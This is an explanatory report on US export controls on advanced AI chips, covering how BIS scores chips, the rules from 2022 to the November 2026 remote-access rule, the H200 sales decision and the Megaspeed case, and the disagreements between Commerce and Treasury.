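# Who Wants What from US Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips

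## What do the US controls on AI chips restrict?

US export controls on advanced AI chips legally limit shipments abroad of the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022 BIS has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has rewritten the rules several times. The rules now also cover the memory inside the chips, the machines that make them and, since November 2026, the renting of computing power from data centres outside China. Security officials, chipmakers, AI developers and memory producers want different things from these rules, and much of what they argue about depends on how BIS scores a chip, who counts as a Chinese buyer, and which kind of licence review applies.

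### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training a model means adjusting those numbers until it gives good answers, and running it means multiplying them by each new input. Both take an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. An AI chip, or accelerator, does thousands of these calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does a few. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents US chipmakers, describes an accelerator as processing logic suited to this work, often with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to move the data, along with networking. HBM is ordinary working memory, DRAM, stacked in layers next to the processor, which would otherwise sit idle waiting for data. Networking is needed because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

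Few companies can supply any of these parts. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the open market, with AMD a distant second, and both rely on foundries, companies that manufacture chips to order. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Three companies make almost all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and on a handful of American and Japanese toolmakers. A newcomer at any stage needs years of practice, and a factory costs tens of billions of dollars. A government with legal power over a few of these companies can therefore slow a country's access to AI chips.

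### How a licence requirement works

An export licence is official permission for a shipment or a series of shipments. BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories, and an exporter checks whether a product in that category needs a licence for the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government departments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications for AI chips under either a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, or case-by-case review, which means it decides each application on its merits. In January 2026, BIS moved one group of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It estimated in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change would bring 100 more applications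 a year.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS also enforces the rule outside the AI business. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for sending foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Chips can also need a new licence after the first sale, either for a "reexport", which sends them from one foreign country to another, or for a "transfer (in-country)", which passes them to a new user within a country.

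### How BIS scores a chip

BIS uses two numbers to decide whether a chip is powerful enough to control. One is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length gives both formats the same score. If the scores differ between formats, BIS uses the highest.

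Nvidia's H100, on which companies trained many well-known models, has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zeros. BIS counts without this shortcut, which leaves about 989 trillion, and multiplies 989 by 16, the number of bits, to get the TPP.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced production processes. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. The controls include this number because a buyer could otherwise join many small chips, each below the TPP limit, into a system as powerful as one built from large chips.

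Control category 3A090 combines the two:

| Entry | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with a performance density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density from 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |

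A companion category, 4A090, covers servers and other computers that contain such chips. Entries a and b exclude gaming processors and other chips not meant for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800.

The H100 exceeds the main limit more than three times over. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 of entry b. A chip below the thresholds can still become restricted, because BIS can inform a company directly that a particular product needs a licence, as the government did for the H20 in April 2025.

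### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS first required licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. The first version covered a chip only if it had both a high processing score and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China, which kept the computing power of its leading chips but had slower connections.

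BIS closed that route in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because chips could reach China through intermediaries. From 17 November 2023, chips going anywhere in the world also needed a licence if they were for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a licence just as the parent does.

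The rules of 2 December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new control categories and eight revised ones for these items. From then on, a Chinese company that designed its own AI chip faced a US control on the foreign HBM the chip needed.

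In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It also created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into tiers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the first tier had 18 countries, and the rule limited how many chips certain approved data-centre operators could place in each country outside it. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the tiers were never put into practice.

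A less famous rule from the same week has lasted longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries, which may not know what a customer's chip is for. It requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless the designer has approved status or there is evidence, such as a low transistor count, that the chip is less powerful.

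The January 2026 rule loosened a control. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the H100's successor, and BIS put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, which has the H100's computing power and faster memory, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of roughly 20,900, is just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has a TPP between 36,000 and 40,000 in its main data-centre versions and remains under a presumption of denial.

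To export chips such as the H200 to China under the eased rules, the exporter must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the sales will not delay US customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from them. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese buyer must control who uses the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export. The easing applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data centre it owns in Malaysia, BIS still starts from a presumption of denial.

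### The November 2026 rule on remote access

These rules did not settle whether Chinese companies could rent AI chips. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) reports that in the mid-2020s they could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

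On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict such renting. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", meaning that it applies at once while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. (Its text refers to "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order on terminology.)

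The central change is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will give large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, of which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

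"Large" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, though The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of 750. It takes only 300 to 330 Blackwell chips to reach the threshold. If a data centre in Japan owns 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 700 of them to a Chinese company, the Chinese share is about 11 million TPP and the supplier does not need the new licence. If it rents out 800, the share is 12.7 million and it does. The supplier still needs a licence if the 800 chips are split between two buildings that share work as a single system, because BIS adds up "linked data centres". WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence.

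Several details widen the control:

- It applies to computing power that goes "to or for" a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this includes a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
- It applies after delivery. If a data centre begins to rent above the limit to Chinese customers a year after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the operator must get a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips.
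- It has no exception for data centres that US companies operate abroad.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, without presuming denial. This licence requirement does not cover shipments of HBM on its own, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new text or images do not qualify for this exemption.

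A separate rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS introduced it because it sees a high risk there of diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to someone who is not allowed to have them. When BIS reviews an application, it considers the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports every month. The reports must include the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026).

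Under this exemption, an American cloud company can bring Blackwell chips into Malaysia without the country licence. But like any other company, it still needs the data-centre licence to rent computing power equivalent to 800 H100s there to a Chinese company.

Suppliers do much of the enforcement work, because they must check their customers' customers. A supplier must obtain records of how the foreign data centre screens its clients, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide these records, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also tell the recipient that a later change of use will need permission.

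Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Katten warns that the introductory part of the rule seems to require a licence after 90 days even from operators that serve only recommender systems, which the rule exempts elsewhere. The transition period may not help some operators, because BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording on chips "for" a Chinese company always covered data centres where such a company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS advises violators to disclose this voluntarily.

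The rule also tightens the presumption for foundries. It removes some of the ways foundries and chip packagers could show that a chip is harmless when its designer, or the designer's parent company, is in China, one of the five added countries or certain others. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Under the United Arab Emirates' own arrangement, the government and approved companies receive chips without a licence, and others need one.

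### The Entity List and the 1260H list

The chip rules go by performance and country. Two government lists go by name, and people often confuse them.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that the department considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Sending them controlled US items requires a licence, and BIS generally presumes denial. The list matters most for goods that other Chinese buyers could get more easily. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, shipped $126 million of machines through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the list. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a $252 million penalty, which was twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum.

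In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later it suspended this rule until November 2026 in response to negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that BIS has since prolonged the suspension.

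The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, identifies companies that the department considers linked to China's military and active in the United States. It mainly restricts the department's own purchasing. Since June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 a wider ban will cover their products when bought through other suppliers. Private US companies may still buy from listed firms, though their customers and investors may disapprove.

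Huawei is on both lists. The US added the internet company Tencent to the 1260H list in January 2025, but this placed no new limit on what chipmakers could sell it. Selling Tencent an H100 already required a licence because the company has its headquarters in China.

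## What do security officials want from the controls, and where do they disagree?

Since 2022 US officials have given five main reasons for restricting AI chips: to keep them from China's military, to keep the largest possible lead in AI, to slow China's own chip industry, to keep other countries on American technology, and to have something to trade in talks with Beijing. These goals often conflict. Refusing to sell China the H200, for example, keeps the chip from China's military, but it also leaves Huawei with customers that Nvidia might have won, and it can upset a trade truce. In November 2026 the conflict became public when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went on television and blamed the Commerce Department for failing to blacklist a company that investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China.

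### The aims in the law and the first rules

BIS issues the chip rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress set out the Act's aims in a statement of policy, now in Title 50 of the US Code. The government may use export controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary to serve US foreign policy or to restrict goods that would harm US security by adding significantly to another country's military potential. Congress also listed specific purposes, such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights.

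In the same statement, Congress treated commercial success as part of national security. It wrote that the United States must keep its lead in science and technology, that this requires American companies to be competitive in world markets, and that the government must keep checking whether its controls harm either. It added that controls by one country alone generally work less well when buyers can get the goods elsewhere. An official who wants to block a chip sale and an official who wants to allow it can therefore both cite the Act. The statement does not mention revenue or trade concessions, though a government could try to fit trade talks under the broad term "foreign policy".

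The first chip rule relied mostly on the military argument. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. They explained that they could not simply ban sales to the Chinese army because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, which makes it hard to tell what a product is for. BIS therefore required Americans who help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips to get a licence even if they cannot find out how the chips will be used.

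This reasoning supports controls on far more than weapons. If any civilian buyer might pass computing power to the army, keeping it from the army means keeping it from everyone in China. BIS also wrote in the same rule that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests.

Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan (2022), President Biden's national security adviser, had argued for a stricter approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was enough, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. He also cited the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken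 its forces.

The two aims lead to different rules. An official who only wants to deny China military uses can stop tightening the controls once the chips China can still buy are of little use to its military. An official who wants the largest possible lead has no such stopping point, because any chip that helps a Chinese company train a better model narrows the lead, even if the company only uses the model to write advertisements.

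Later texts made the other aims explicit. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced rules to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips. A month later, the AI Diffusion Rule added the aim of deciding whose technology the rest of the world would use. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would help build a "trusted technological ecosystem" around the world, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia replied that the rule would squander America's technological advantage.

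### What changed under the second Trump administration

The Trump administration kept the military argument but gave more weight to selling chips abroad. When it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, promised to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Officials began to speak of exporting the "American tech stack", a package of US chips, software, models and cloud services.

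Officials found it hard to turn their security aims into a rule. In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft that would have replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, the department considered asking foreign countries for investment in US data centres or for security guarantees in return for 200,000 chips or more. Orders of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from the buyer's government. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views inside the administration on how to combine worldwide sales with security.

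Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not always favored sales. McCulloch (2025) reports in *5 Key Takeaways From The Confirmation Hearing* that Lutnick, at his confirmation hearing in January 2025, promised to be rigorous in restricting technology and said that when the United States tells China no, "the answer's got to be no". He partly blamed Nvidia's chips for the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model had startled investors that month.

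Bargaining is the aim with the least support in official texts, and the evidence for it comes mainly from what officials said and did. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. During trade talks with China in Geneva and London, US negotiators insisted that the H20 was not negotiable. In July the government reversed itself and promised licences. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, Bessent then acknowledged that the H20 had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". At around the same time Washington lifted controls on chip design software in return for Chinese sales of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

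In August 2025 the government also began to take a share of the money, letting H20 sales go ahead on condition that Nvidia and AMD paid it 15% of the revenue. TechRadar's *15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip sales to go to US* reports that 20 security experts had written to Lutnick to oppose the sales, arguing that chips suited to running AI models would also run autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. Deborah Elms, a trade specialist at the Hinrich Foundation, objected to the payment itself: "You either have a national security problem or you don't." A payment to the US Treasury does not reduce any danger the H20 poses in Chinese hands, and there is no security reason to restrict a harmless chip.

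A government can argue that some chips are less dangerous than others, and that it may accept a small risk for a large enough gain elsewhere. But making that trade gives the Chinese government a reason to ask for more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports former officials' concern that the new approach could contradict the past US practice of rejecting Chinese attempts to negotiate over security controls.

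### The December 2025 decision on the H200

According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X could be sold to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS put the policy into its rules in January. The reasoning, often called "managed access", was roughly that Chinese companies will get chips from somewhere, and the United States is better off if they buy slightly outdated American ones than if they pay Huawei to improve its own.

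David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has argued publicly that every order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei loses, along with some of the money and experience Huawei needs to catch up. In his argument, Chinese programmers also stay with Nvidia's software, which makes a later switch more expensive, and American companies keep the newest chips to themselves. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials similarly concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence as long as China could not get Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's next two generations.

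The administration also argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This was a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had declared outdated in 2022. In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. Staying ahead is much easier than the earlier goal of keeping the largest possible lead. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

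The value of keeping a buyer one chip generation behind depends on how many chips it can get as well as how good each one is. By the score BIS uses, a Blackwell chip has about 2.3 to 2.5 times the computing power of an H200. A buyer can make up much of that difference with more chips, but they need more electricity, space and networking. For training a large model, which already takes thousands of chips, an H200 is slower and more expensive to run than a Blackwell but still useful.

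Managed access also works only if H200s replace Huawei chips. If Chinese companies want more computing power than all their suppliers together can provide, they will buy both, and the H200 sales will add to what China has. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, rejects the premise of managed access and calls looser controls a voluntary surrender of one of the most decisive American advantages. He argues that US restrictions cannot have caused China's push for its own chips, since its leaders had made this a top priority and spent heavily on it before the controls existed. That answers the charge that the controls started the push, but they may still have sped it up, for example by sending Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

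The US government collects the 25% charge as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics had already questioned the 15% arrangement for the H20. On 14 January 2026, a day after BIS released the H200 rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips that are not for the US technology supply chain, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia ships them to the United States for testing, and the government collects the tariff as they enter, before they go on to China. The BIS rule fits this arrangement because it eases licensing only for chips that leave from the United States.

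### Nearly 880,000 chips approved, none shipped by May 2026

For most of 2026 the public did not know how many chips BIS had approved, because licence applications are confidential. In December 2025 two senior Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, had written to Kessler to demand information about the planned sales under the Export Control Reform Act (Rep. Gregory Meeks's office, 2025). On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used powers under the same Act to publish the records.

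Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists some of the buyers. Nvidia could send 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and AMD received similar-sized approvals for subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy nearly 100,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD combined.

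Based on the H200's performance score, the approved chips would have had the computing power of 350,000 to 390,000 Blackwells. Alibaba's 75,000 chips alone are about 100 times the amount that a data centre abroad may now rent to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence.

Some of the buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers a military risk, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The list does not bar such sales, but approving them is awkward for a policy that began as a way to keep computing power from China's military. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a New York Times investigation, which found that some of the approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers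 of the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, doubted that the Commerce Department had made any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia replied that the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The department had also turned down or left undecided about three quarters of the chips that companies requested.

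None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, the date of the records. Nvidia said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", so it is unclear whether it delivered any between May and November. The records give no reason for the delay, but the Chinese government probably had more to do with it than the US government.

In August 2025 Chinese regulators steered state-backed buyers away from the H20, and many cancelled their contracts. After Trump's announcement in December, officials from China's planning agency and its industry ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they wanted and for what, Tom's Hardware reports. The officials were considering limiting imports and requiring buyers to also invest in Chinese chips such as Huawei's. China's internet regulator separately worried that Nvidia's new location-tracking software could give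 outsiders access to sensitive systems.

Chinese companies themselves were keen to buy H200s. A manager at SuperCloud, a Chinese cloud provider, told Reuters that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia chips for training and that he expected the big companies to discreetly buy a lot of H200s. Supply was another obstacle, since Nvidia had reduced H200 production in favour of Blackwell and Rubin. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, so they had less reason to press their government for permission to buy H200s.

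Beijing's conditions undermine the argument for managed access. If a company may import an H200 only when it also buys from Huawei, the sale takes nothing away from Huawei. By January, Sacks himself was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the US strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Beijing's resistance can be read as proof that he was right about the threat to Huawei, but a plan to keep China dependent on American chips needs the Chinese government's cooperation, and there was little reason to expect it.

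### The Megaspeed case

While officials argued over the H200, the more powerful Blackwell chips were reaching Southeast Asia legally. One buyer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, ran data centres in Malaysia and other countries and rented computing power to Chinese companies. Estimates of its purchases range from more than $4 billion in Nvidia chips to as much as $13 billion in servers that contain them.

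US officials worried that Megaspeed had physically moved chips to China, which would have been illegal all along. They also worried that it rented chips to Chinese customers from Malaysia, which BIS did not clearly prohibit until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys US export law. Prosecutors have not charged it.

The Commerce Department began to investigate Megaspeed in 2024. According to a November 2026 account by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), in May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore looked into whether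 someone had made false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and might have gone on from there.

McGuire says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), and he asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Putting Megaspeed on the Entity List would have bound every supplier of controlled US goods, not just Nvidia. The Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted it listed for months, Bessent said on 13 November 2026. "Commerce has the pen," he added, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

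The Commerce Department added no one to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row* reports that the administration held off on adding DeepSeek, the Chinese memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing. Trump gave a similar explanation for Megaspeed's absence from the list, suggesting that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, the department was delaying additions partly to protect the trade truce.

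A scandal at Nvidia forced the issue. In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to do so. He told a Senate committee on 3 December that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, though he accepted that others had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

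On the day of his return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why the listing had taken so long.

Officials and critics then disagreed about whether the listing had any effect. McGuire noticed that BIS had left out a note it usually attaches in such cases, which extends the ban to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he argued, the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's ability to buy them. BIS answered that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chips were made.

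BIS appears to be right about advanced chips. As Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains, the foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide, so the missing note matters mainly for less powerful products. The listing also came four days after the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It added a stricter review, since BIS decides applications for those countries case by case but generally refuses them for listed companies. The same listing would have made a bigger difference a year earlier, before the country requirement existed.

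### Why Treasury wrote a Commerce rule

The same disagreement shaped the November rule on renting chips abroad. BIS issued the rule in Kessler's name but attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from its own rule and could reflect a breakdown in coordination between agencies.

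The other departments could write the rule, but they needed Commerce because BIS, which administers the export rules, had to issue it. They wanted the rule because renting had become one of China's main sources of computing power. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates renting could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. An official who wants the largest possible lead has little reason to block shipments to China if Chinese developers can use the same chips over the internet.

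Commerce had reason to be reluctant because it promotes American sales abroad as well as controlling them. *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) traces the quarrel to this dual role, with Commerce wanting to sell and Treasury wanting a tougher line on China. BIS also doubted its legal authority. Its earlier advice had left rented computing power outside its rules, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Treasury and the National Security Council went ahead although Congress had not passed the bill, and a court may eventually have to decide whether they had the authority to do so.

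The scandal determined when the rule came out, but the stated reasons for it were mostly older. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under Biden, said that the controversy around Jensen Huang drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the reasons BIS refers to in the rule as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the global military balance. Apart from the cyberattacks, these are close to the reasons given in October 2022.

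Beijing reacted much as the cautious side had feared. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United States was overstretching the idea of national security and violating understandings between the two countries, and he promised "necessary measures". On the day BIS released the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet Xi Jinping.

Bessent defended trading away the H20 restrictions in 2025, and Lutnick started out as a hardliner, so it would be too simple to call Treasury the hawks and Commerce the doves. Bessent did not openly reject the H200 decision either. He said Trump had made it clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with licences for the H200, the H100's successor. No department has publicly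 proposed selling Blackwell chips to China. The departments openly disagree about how strictly to police chips reaching China through third countries, and how much tension with Beijing that is worth.

Trump did not choose between the two views. On the day of the rule, he described one as not wanting to insult China and the other as going "down and dirty", and said he could not call either wrong. He also defended sales of chips below the most advanced level as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

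### How Commerce defends itself

The Commerce Department mainly responds that it started the Megaspeed investigation itself. In their joint statement, it and the Justice Department cite the records request, the visit to Singapore and the transfer of the case to prosecutors. They also say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that penalties have risen 18-fold since the Biden years, though they give no figures for that comparison. A person familiar with the Megaspeed investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia did not intervene in it.

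All of this concerns the criminal case, but Bessent's complaint was about the Entity List. BIS can list a company without a conviction or even a charge. When it finally listed Megaspeed, it cited a significant risk of diversion, and prosecutors had not charged anyone there. Secrecy can hardly explain the wait, because Megaspeed had known of the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Trump's explanation, that Lutnick did not want to provoke China, fits the facts better and would also account for the 100 or more other companies that the department left alone.

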